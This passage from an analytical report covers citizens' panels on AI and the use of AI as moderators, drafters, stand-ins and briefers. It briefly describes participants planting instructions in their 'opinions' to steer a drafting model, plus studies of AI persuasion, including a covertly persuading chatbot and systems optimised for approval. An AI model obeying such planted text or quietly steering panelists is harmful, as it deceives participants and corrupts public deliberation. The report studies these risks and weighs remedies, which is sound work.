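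Oversight committees are common and sensible, but the case for them rests on experience. Opponents are good at spotting each other's exaggerations, so a committee that includes both sides will probably catch many of them, though it will not catch an assumption that both sides share, such as the Danish expectation in 1995 that gene therapy would soon work. The French committee of 1998 left out interest groups, so it could not be relied on to catch even the exaggerations.

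Letting panelists choose their own experts is also recommended but has not been tested in a controlled experiment. It lets them call experts from a discipline the organisers forgot. But people who trust experts with similar values may also choose them, so a panel with few members of one outlook could end up with a narrower set of witnesses than a good committee would have picked.

Another safeguard, which has had some testing outside panels, is to warn people about attempts to politicise the science. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) reports survey experiments on fracking and carbon nanotubes with nationally representative American samples. The warnings weakened the effect of politicisation and made people more responsive to information that scientists agreed on. Organisers could easily warn panelists in this way, but where the range of expert opinion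 is itself in dispute, they would first have to decide which side was politicising the science.

Parallel panels with different briefings would be the most informative safeguard, but also the most expensive. The English juries on modified food in 2003 made this comparison by accident, but their questions and sponsors differed as well as their witnesses. A proper test needs many panels. Suppose one briefing produces 60 per cent support and another 40 per cent. If everyone decided independently, researchers would need about 97 people per briefing, or seven panels of 15, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But panelists influence one another, and even a correlation of 0.1 between opinions within a panel would raise the number to 16 panels per briefing.

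Few sponsors would pay for 32 panels. A cheaper option is to test several versions of a briefing, each on a few hundred survey respondents, before the panel meets. If opinions depend heavily on the headline or the order of the paragraphs, the organisers can show the panelists more than one version and tell them how respondents' opinions differed between versions.

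## Citizens' panels on artificial intelligence

Many people who join a panel on artificial intelligence have already used it, an advantage that members of panels on geoengineering and gene therapy lacked. But using a chatbot does little to help them decide who should be responsible for an AI system's choice of job applicants, and even less to help them judge a society that AI has transformed. Organisers have mostly asked panels about AI tools and the rules for them.

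### Accuracy and explanation

In 2019 two British citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, considered how far AI systems should have to explain their decisions. Each had 18 members and sat for five days. The jurors chose between three imaginary systems, the most accurate of which could explain its decisions the least. They did this for four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants and deciding whether to offer an offender rehabilitation. In the two medical situations they preferred accuracy, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanation at least as much. They reasoned that an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time, and help people find and correct bias. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues published the results in 2021.

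The distinction between diagnosis and recruitment is a good one. Doctors can usually find out later whether a patient had a stroke, so an accurate system is one that gets the facts right. But nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A recruitment system's "accuracy" may therefore only measure how often it agrees with past managers, including their prejudices, and an explanation is one of the few ways to notice this. However, the organisers' question assumed that accuracy and explanation conflict, when in practice an explicable system is sometimes just as accurate. The votes show the jurors' priorities if a hospital has to choose, but they do not justify buying an inexplicable system without first looking for an equally accurate one that can be explained.

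An Irish jury of 24 people considered AI in health care between September and December 2024. Its organiser, IPPOSI, brings together patient groups, scientists and industry. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, the jury based its 25 recommendations on the belief that AI "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them". The jury wanted a statutory regulator that could license AI and penalise breaches, an independent commissioner to handle complaints from the public, and plans to keep patients safe if a system failed.

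Somebody could agree with both the British and the Irish jurors, but it is hard to keep a doctor in charge and still get the benefits of an accurate system whose decisions can't be explained. Suppose the system is right in 95 per cent of cases and the doctor in 85 per cent. A doctor who always overrules the system reduces accuracy to 85 per cent, and one who never does adds nothing to it. The doctor can improve the results only by recognising the system's mistakes, which is difficult when it gives no reasons. Patients may still want a doctor for other reasons, such as having somebody to talk to and hold responsible.

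### Two European panels and the charge of "citizenwashing"

The European Commission and the Belgian government have each held a citizens' panel on digital technology. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed every session of both and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the panels served to build support for existing policy. "Citizenwashing", a charge similar to that of engineered consent, means creating the illusion of acting for the public without seriously considering what people say.

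The Commission's panel in early 2023 was about virtual worlds, the online spaces often called the metaverse. Over three weekends, 150 people from across the European Union considered what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". The question presupposed that virtual worlds should be developed. Missions Publiques, one of the contractors that ran the panel, had lobbied the Commission to hold one on technology.

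On the second day, participants cut up magazines to make collages of utopian and dystopian virtual worlds in 2050. According to Petit and Oleart, they did not yet know enough to connect these visions with reality, but the visions became the basis of the final recommendations. Experts answered the participants' questions only at the end of the first weekend, while an improvisational theatre troupe gave joke answers to the same questions. At the second session, the organisers showed a promotional film by the carmaker Renault and presented no critical view of it. In the last working session, one participant was still asking what the metaverse was. Of the panel's 23 recommendations, only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

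The Belgian panel brought together 60 people in Brussels for three weekends in early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the Union's main law on the subject, two months earlier. The organisers gave participants no initial briefing but did provide a list of books and films, including *Black Mirror*, a dystopian television series, and a book by the president of Microsoft. More than 40 experts took part. Most came from research, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. The panel's nine messages often mentioned risks, but their proposals were mainly about keeping Europe competitive.

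The Belgian organisers changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion, because they thought participants had become too critical of AI. This would have been reasonable if the earlier briefings had been one-sided, but Petit and Oleart had heard no expert attack the technology outright, so the organisers seem to have been correcting the participants' opinions.

It is harder to show that the panels' design produced their conclusions. No other panel heard from trade unions and campaigners before answering the same questions, and the sixty Belgians might have wanted Europe to compete in AI anyway. A Swiss assembly that chose its own issues also asked for more AI research funding.

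### French-speaking Switzerland, 2025

The Swiss assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and funded it jointly with a foundation. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers sent a questionnaire to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and the organisers drew 40 of them by a weighted lottery. The weighting corrected most of the surplus of graduates among the volunteers, but it could not correct for whatever made the other 97 per cent of those contacted unwilling or unable to come.

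On the first weekend, participants heard from experts and two members of parliament and identified eight groups of issues. On the second, they reduced these to five and wrote proposals, editing the text together on a large screen. They did not use AI. Their 20 proposals included:

- a new federal office for AI, and long-term public funding for research;
- public education about AI, and more money for sports clubs, theatre and scouts so that people keep meeting one another;
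- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and help for people who have to change careers;
- a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use or modify their work;
- an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, and a federal task force against cybercrime.

The participants summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master". They did not want AI to make decisions in their place and called for limits on its ability to decide autonomously. This is the most far-reaching demand in the report, but it appears in the preamble. None of the 20 proposals specifies a decision that AI must not make, so an official trying to carry out the demand would have to guess whether it applied to a tax assessment, a medical diagnosis or a satnav route.

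The proposal on research funding gives EPFL and Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped to develop, as examples of where the money should go. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center had given the introductory lecture, which covered Swiss AI projects, and had spoken again the next day. The French panel of 1998 also asked for more public research after hearing public researchers praise it. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they had no other briefing to compare it with. However, 57 per cent of the survey's respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies, so the participants may have needed little persuading.

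By the end, participants had a more favourable view of AI on average. Members of the closed groups in the British debate on genetically modified crops had become more worried as they studied the subject, so learning about a technology does not always shift opinion in the same direction. The Swiss assembly had no control group, and nobody in government had promised to respond to its proposals.

### Polls sponsored by AI companies

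AI companies have become important sponsors of public deliberation. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Meta has sponsored a series of deliberative polls with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

The October 2023 poll was about which principles should guide chatbots when they deal with users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in four countries discussed 38 proposals in small groups by video over a weekend and questioned experts. Another 1,108 people answered the poll's two surveys but did not join the discussions. An advisory committee checked the briefing material, which gave arguments for and against each proposal.

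| Country | Thought AI had a positive impact, before | After | Had used a chatbot, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 78% | 82% | 62% | 74% |
| Germany | 56% | 61% | 62% | 69% |
| Spain | 66% | 75% | 64% | 74% |
| United States | 50% | 54% | 60% | 71% |

The briefing taught participants about a fault of AI, and they still became more favourable to it. Agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States. Some participants had tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, so their new opinions may have come partly from using it. Goyal and colleagues reanalysed this poll and found that opinions also moved among people who took no part, a change the table does not subtract.

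Chang and colleagues' claim that the results can be generalised to each country's population is doubtful. Recruiters interviewed more than 16,000 people, of whom a third were interested and fewer than a tenth took part. Sixty per cent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas a Pew Research Center survey four months later found that 23 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The questions were worded differently, but that does not easily explain so large a gap. Weighting the results by age, sex and education does not correct for participants' unusual interest in chatbots.

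Meta chose the four countries, all of which had many Meta users. The proposals came under twelve questions, such as whether a chatbot should remember past conversations, discuss offensive topics, seem human or take part in a romantic relationship. All twelve were about how a chatbot should behave or how people should use one, rather than who should profit from chatbots, who should pay for any harm or whether a company should release one. Participants in the British synthetic biology dialogue had asked about purpose and profit first.

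A year later, Meta and Stanford held another poll, this time on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a sample of nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with 1,033 controls. Participants wanted agents to remember earlier conversations, especially if users could control this. They also favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

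The Swiss assembly came close to the opposite view, urging people to keep human friends and avoid humanising AI. The difference may be cultural, but the participants also had different tasks. People who have to choose between a warm agent and a cold one may well prefer the warm one, but if they can put anything on the agenda, they may ask whether people should confide in agents at all.

In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in sponsoring a poll of 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if agents protected privacy and needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead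 of guessing them.

This is another conditional approval, and the condition may protect users less than it seems to. Suppose an agent gets one action in fifty seriously wrong, and a user who glances at a confirmation screen notices half of these mistakes. One action in a hundred then goes seriously wrong, and the chance of at least one serious mistake over 100 actions is about 63 per cent. Final approval therefore protects occasional users much better than people who use an agent all day.

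Because the poll has six sponsors, no single company can build it around its own product, but all six have an interest in people using agents. Independent academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing material. One of them, the Collective Intelligence Project, also advised the forum, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. The lab planned a larger forum for 2026. That summer it also invited companies and researchers to a symposium on "the key factors that drive the adoption of AI technologies", according to its *Understanding AI Adoption*. Polls that show companies which safeguards customers want are useful for understanding adoption, whether or not they also give the public any control.

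A company can act on a panel's results quickly, as Novo Nordisk did, but it can also ignore them. After criticism, Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results, and Stanford arranged to report back to participants, including those who took part as early as 2022. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the poll's findings without naming any product that changed because of them.

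Stanford also ran a poll in October 2025 in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on predictive algorithms, which help make decisions about jobs, health care and housing, among other things. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the topics. They included the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and use such systems, which the chatbot poll did not cover. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. Because the Colorado sample had only 52 people, its opinions would have to differ from the national sample's by about 15 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

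### Familiar and new demands

Much of what these panels asked for would have been familiar to panelists in the 1990s. Earlier verdicts also called for an independent regulator, public education, public research, penalties for companies and labelling. In the Swiss survey, 90 per cent of respondents thought that AI systems should always tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and participants in the 2025 poll on agents also gave this disclosure a high priority.

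The Swiss assembly wanted to certify human work, which puts the burden on authors who do not use AI, whereas a label on modified food puts it on the maker of the new product. Authors who do not use AI have a reason to apply for certification, while people who pass off AI's work as their own have a strong reason to avoid a label on AI work. The assembly suggested a tamper-proof digital signature as proof. A signature can establish who signed a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the signatory wrote it.

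Other demands are new or nearly new. Panels on AI have asked that its decisions be explained and that a person make the final decision, and they have worried that people might become emotionally dependent on it. Panels on crops and nanoparticles had no reason to raise these points. Earlier panels had discussed jobs, but the NanoJury hoped nanotechnology would create them, while the Swiss assembly wanted AI providers to pay for job losses.

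The assembly also wanted everyone to remain free not to use AI. Some of the American panels of 2008 had asked for a similar right to refuse enhancement. A right not to use AI lets people avoid a chatbot they dislike, but it doesn't protect them from an employer who uses AI to sort applications. That protection requires rules about what others may do with AI, which Colorado's law attempts to set.

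The Danish, Canadian and Australian food panels of 1999 all wanted governments to act on monopolies or corporate concentration. The Swiss assembly made no such proposal, although half of the people surveyed beforehand had little or no trust in technology companies.

### Tools in use and a transformed society

| Panel | People | Subject | How far ahead participants looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2019 | 36 | Accuracy and explanation | Imagined systems in existing services |
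| European Commission, 2023 | 150 | Virtual worlds | To 2050 in the collages |
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | 1,545 | Chatbots | Products already in use |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | AI in Europe | About five years |
| Ireland, 2024 | 24 | AI in health care | Present and expected uses |
| Meta and Stanford, 2024 | Nearly 900 | AI agents | Products then emerging |
| United States and Colorado, 2025 | 254 | A law on predictive algorithms | Present uses |
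| Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | AI in general | Mostly present policy |
| Six companies and Stanford, 2025 | 503 | AI agents | Present and emerging products |

None of these panels received a detailed description of a society in which AI does most paid work or makes most public decisions, and then judged whether they would want to live in it. The Swiss participants came closest when they called an "all-AI" world neither desirable nor appealing, but they did not say what such a world would contain. The collages of 2050 depicted the most distant future but were based on the least information. Even the American forum of 2008 gave panelists a more definite future to judge than any of the AI panels did.

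In a 2026 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 36.6 per cent of 1,103 participants in 69 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The organisers warn that the poll was not nationally representative. The result does not directly contradict the Swiss assembly, since a person can think that AI would decide better and still not want it to decide.

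Several organisations want to hold larger deliberations. In February 2025 Missions Publiques and the Stanford lab launched a coalition that aims to have more than 10,000 people around the world deliberate about governing AI. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five options, including an independent global assembly and a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports.

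Ireland has the most concrete official proposal for a national assembly, and its earlier assemblies on marriage and abortion led to referendums. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee on AI included a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology among its 85 recommendations (SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025)). The committee repeated the call in June 2026. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan of Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, said the assembly would consider how the country should deal with AI's transformation of every sector of the economy (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That task is much broader than any given to the earlier panels.

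The Irish government has so far chosen other bodies over a citizens' assembly. In October 2026 the prime minister, Micheál Martin, planned to chair a new cabinet committee on AI (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact*, 2026). The next day he announced a forum on AI's effects in the workplace and urged critics of the technology to focus on the positives (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). Geoghegan was still proposing a citizens' assembly on 3 November (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026), but by early December there was no public sign that the government had agreed to hold one.

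## AI systems as briefers, facilitators and stand-ins for citizens

The Swiss assembly wrote its proposals without AI, but in Meta's 2023 poll on chatbots, software moderated the small-group discussions instead of a person. AI systems can also draft the statement a group agrees on, speak for absent citizens, and answer panelists' questions in place of an expert. The evidence is most reassuring for moderation, where the software has little influence over what people conclude.

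### Moderating discussion

More than 30,000 people used Stanford University's online deliberation platform between 2018 and 2025. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how it works. Eight to 15 people meet by video and join a queue to speak. The software limits the length of each turn and privately prompts quiet members, sometimes suggesting an argument the group has hardly discussed. It displays arguments the organisers have checked, and the group votes anonymously on procedure. Human supervisors deal with reports of abuse. The software does not summarise, take sides or correct false statements, and Stanford's human moderators had followed the same rules.

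In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned people to deliberate face to face with a human moderator, on an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without a human moderator. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Good deliberation regardless of mode* that the 671 participants discussed drug policy and fuel taxes. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted similarly in all three settings, and that this mostly held in a later comparison in Nepal, where participants used audio only.

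With about 220 people in each setting, the trial had at best an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely opinions vary), so it could have missed a modest difference. Similar shifts in opinion also do not show that people reasoned equally well in both settings. But *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports a consistent result from a poll of 962 Americans who discussed climate policy on the platform. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together, as they had in an earlier face-to-face poll.

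These findings support using software as a timekeeper. A chatbot that interprets the discussion has more influence over it, which can help or harm. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which three people had to choose the best of three candidates, each knowing different facts. A chatbot that facilitated the whole group was better at bringing out the facts in favour of the right candidate than one that helped members individually, or than having no chatbot. But at least two members ended up with all those facts in only half of the groups it facilitated. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that a bot could widen the range of arguments even when people knew it was a bot. A lay panel could use such a bot to find arguments it had missed, though somebody would have to decide which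 ones were worth adding.

### Drafting a statement the group can endorse

The best-known drafting system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. It worked as follows:

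1. About five people each wrote a short opinion in private.
2. A language model wrote many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings as if counting votes in an election, and showed the group the leading candidates.
5. The participants ranked these themselves, then wrote private criticisms of the winner.
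6. The system produced revised statements from the criticisms, and the participants voted again.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs. The researchers picked one participant at random from each group of six, trained them and offered a bonus for statements the others preferred. The mediators also had no chance to revise their drafts in response to criticism. The result shows that the machine could write better first drafts than a briefly trained amateur, which is useful because most panels consist of amateurs who have to write their report late at night.

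Participants preferred the system's revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time, and a further experiment showed that seeing it later did not fully explain this preference. Groups that used the system were less divided afterwards, while groups that only exchanged opinions were not. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the first drafts represented minorities roughly in proportion to their size, and the revisions gave them somewhat more weight.

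However, a statement that everyone can endorse may have little content. Suppose two people want to ban a crop, two want to allow it with monitoring, and one thinks the government should "weigh the risks and benefits carefully". If the first four all rank the vague statement second, it beats both the ban and monitoring by three votes to two, and wins although only one person ranked it first. Danish panels could also settle on vague wording when they looked for a text that all members could accept, but they had at least argued about the alternatives, whereas users of the Habermas Machine never spoke to one another.

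*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found that none was best both at representing the participants and at giving a policymaker something to act on. The ranking of methods is uncertain because language models did the scoring, and on only ten deliberations. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a more basic objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

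Drafting systems also let participants cheat by submitting an "opinion" that contains instructions to the language model, which the model may follow. On an ordinary panel, someone who wants to change the text has to persuade the other people in the room. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines how such instructions can distort the drafted consensus.

Others have used AI to make people accept a decision they disagree with. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer ask people about their experiences of work, then let participants explore a display of those experiences that included recordings of the speakers. All 181 participants in the experiment saw decisions go against their stated preferences, but those who had used the display thought the process more legitimate and trusted it more. This is valuable if the decision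 was fair. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the display works only for fair decisions, so a sponsor could also use it to manipulate people into accepting an unfair one.

### Standing in for absent citizens

Low and colleagues built a public website on which AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and joins discussions on its own. Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email points them to a contribution that may misrepresent them.

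The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a similarity measure where 1 means that two texts match, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as uniform, and longer notes did not help. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may hold more distinctive views. But the most likely explanation is that the models filled gaps in their information about users with the same stock answers.

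In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, published *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a larger study of agents that represent people in making AI policy. They first ran 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents, using personas invented by a language model in place of citizens. The agents agreed at the earliest opportunity every time. To force some disagreement, the researchers then had them divide a budget among four priorities, including limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

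In 5,947 of these budget discussions, again with invented personas, the researchers measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched what its persona wanted. If the persona wanted shares *p*₁ to *p*₄ and the group chose *q*₁ to *q*₄, the match was 100 − ½Σ|*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|. Agents had more influence if their personas told them to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to ask for specific numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. A citizen's influence would therefore depend partly on their skill at instructing an agent and on which company's model they used.

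Only the last experiment involved real people. Each of 746 Americans tried three processes: joining a discussion with four AI agents, having an agent represent them in one, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. They liked joining the discussion best and the single system least. Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part directly, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The table compares these results with those for their other two measures, using their published effects in standard deviations.

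| Measure | Agent's advantage over single AI | Direct participation's advantage over single AI | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Side-by-side comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The 68 per cent is the highest of the three satisfaction figures. None of the four measures shows whether the agents reached the decision the people would have reached. "Direct participation" meant one human among four machines, so the study had no human panel for comparison. When the researchers asked people to compare the agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but none of the respondents had tried such a discussion.

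Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but their own preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly. An agent can accurately represent what someone thought at the interview but fail to predict what they would think after deliberating, which is what a lay panel is meant to find out. A proper test would have the same people deliberate both in person and through agents, then check whether the two verdicts differ more than those of two human panels. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

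### Whether people will take part

Organisers may have trouble finding people willing to join a panel run by AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 experiment in which 1,850 Germans read descriptions of tasks such as summarising arguments or checking facts, and were told at random that either a human or an AI system would do each one. People were less willing to join when AI did the task, and they expected the deliberation to be worse. The difference was smaller among people who saw benefits in AI and larger among those who worried about its risks.

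*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports that people who have used the Stanford platform rate it at least as highly as participants rate human moderators. This is compatible with the German finding, since the Germans judged only a description, and people put off by the idea never get to rate the experience. But losing those people skews the panel towards people who like AI. If half the population likes AI, and 6 per cent of them accept an invitation compared with 4 per cent of everyone else, 60 per cent of the panel will like AI. This might do little harm on a panel about road pricing, but it would bias one about AI. Recruiters could correct for it by asking about attitudes to AI and balancing the panel accordingly, as the Australian genome editing jury did with opinions on genome editing.

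### Answering panelists' questions

A chatbot can answer panelists' questions at any hour, in simple language, without making them feel foolish. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports a Californian trial in which a chatbot called BallotBot improved voters' ability to answer complex questions by 18 per cent, with strong benefits for less educated voters. Besides improving factual understanding, a briefer can also change what people want.

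Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much talking to an AI model can change people's political opinions. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models instructed to change the participant's mind on a political issue. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average and shifted opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a short message it had written, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

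The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the most persuasive settings were also the least accurate:

| | Average setting | Most persuasive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

By these figures, an average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim, and the most persuasive kind contained six or seven. The inaccuracies do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more convincing. They were more likely a by-product of making so many claims. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are probably out of date, but a panelist still would not have time to check 22 claims in nine minutes.

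*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment in which people were given a chatbot for everyday use that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks their opinions had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36. The subject rarely came up, and 40 per cent of those with this chatbot never saw it mentioned. The small effect is less reassuring for lay panels, which are much more like the openly persuasive conversation because organisers pay panelists to spend days on one subject.

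A briefer would normally have instructions to inform, not persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models that had no instruction to persuade. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, which the researchers take as a sign that the influence was broadly beneficial. But the polls had also brought opinions closer together, which the chatbots did not do. Also, 34 of the 65 proposals came from Meta's poll about chatbots, so on that subject the study judged AI companies' products against a poll that an AI company had sponsored.

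When panelists talk to a chatbot privately, they also no longer share a briefing. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and its answers changed much more than their opinions did. Two panelists who start with different views could therefore come away with different accounts of the evidence. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) proposes a sensible alternative, in which everyone first studies the same material and then uses a chatbot to explore it.

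### The briefer's conflict of interest

An AI company has an interest in what people decide about AI, so a panel on the subject should be wary of a briefing from that company's product. Even an accurate briefing could be slanted. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic partly because AI developers have taken an interest in it as a response to job losses. A chatbot could describe the policy accurately but treat the job losses as inevitable, leaving panelists to decide only how to live with them. Levidow made the same complaint about panels on genetically modified crops.

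The conflict is sharper when an AI system explains its own plan, because it chooses the proposal, the alternatives to compare it with and which facts to treat as relevant, and it also answers the objections. This conflict does not depend on whether the system wants anything. Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive by generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and using a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. The Habermas Machine similarly picks statements by predicted approval. If developers train a system to produce plans that people approve, it may learn to write better plans, better sales pitches or both, and developers cannot tell which from the approval rate.

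A persuasive briefer also makes a panel's approval less informative. Suppose half of all plans are good, and after a neutral briefing panels approve 80 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones. An approved plan then has a 73 per cent chance of being good (0.8/(0.8 + 0.3)). If a persuasive briefer raises the approval rates to 95 and 80 per cent, that chance falls to 54 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent chance for a plan no panel has considered.

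Human briefers have conflicts of interest too, as the French public scientists did when they told a panel that public research was neutral. But panelists could question those scientists in front of their critics, and the scientists could not hold a separate, tailored conversation with every panelist at once.

### Possible remedies

Rival AI systems could check each other's briefings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites research in which debates between persuasive models led to more truthful answers. But researchers can measure truthfulness only on questions with known answers, and questions about life in a proposed future don't have them yet. Rivals may also share the same blind spots. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models shifted opinions, and Habermolt's agents sounded alike whichever model they used. A rival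 would probably catch a false statistic but might well miss an assumption that all the companies' models had learned.

Panels have used human witnesses since 1987, but as far as published studies show, those witnesses have never cross-examined an AI system about its own plan. They would be at a disadvantage in a written exchange, because AI systems are now more persuasive than experts in that format (*AI out-persuades expert humans*). Organisers could reduce the disadvantage by having the system submit a written case of limited length and giving the witnesses time to study it before the panel meets. If the plan is too complicated for any human expert to assess, the panel should treat that as a reason for caution.

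Publishing transcripts is the easiest remedy to adopt. The Stanford platform already records and transcribes discussions, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that checking can keep up with the volume. They used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. A panel could have every answer checked overnight and hear the corrections before it votes. But a transcript does not show what the system left out, and omission was the problem when experts told the Danish gene therapy panel that treatments could not be patented.

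Organisers could also bar the AI system that wrote a plan from briefing the panel, moderating its discussion or drafting its verdict. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment from spring 2026 that tested two AI roles separately. About 400 students discussed AI in higher education, and the researchers varied whether AI helped them learn and whether it helped combine their views. The same design could compare panels that an AI system briefs on its own plan with panels that hear about the plan only from humans. If the first group approved the plan much more often, organisers would know that the briefing, and not just the plan, had persuaded people.

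## What the cases share, and what carries over to futures proposed by AI

Lay panels have mostly given sensible reasons for their verdicts, and a few have shown that they learned some facts. Hardly anyone has checked whether a different briefing would have changed a panel's verdict, or whether people were later glad of that verdict. The table compares the main cases on the five tests.

| Case | Facts | Reasons | Stability under a different briefing | Agreement with other panels | Later endorsement |
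|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, modified animals and gene therapy, 1992–95 | Incomplete account of patents | Careful distinctions between uses of animals | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Norway and New Zealand, modified food and plants, 1996 | No evidence | Mostly sound | No evidence | Both cautious, but only Norway saw no need | Both panels reconvened within four years |
| France, modified crops, 1998 | Accepted that public research was neutral | Sound conditions, but none to stop farmers' dependence on companies | No evidence | Conditions similar to those abroad | No evidence |
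| Denmark, Canada and Australia, modified food, 1999 | No evidence | Good on labels and corporate power | No evidence | Agreed on labels, split on a pause | No evidence |
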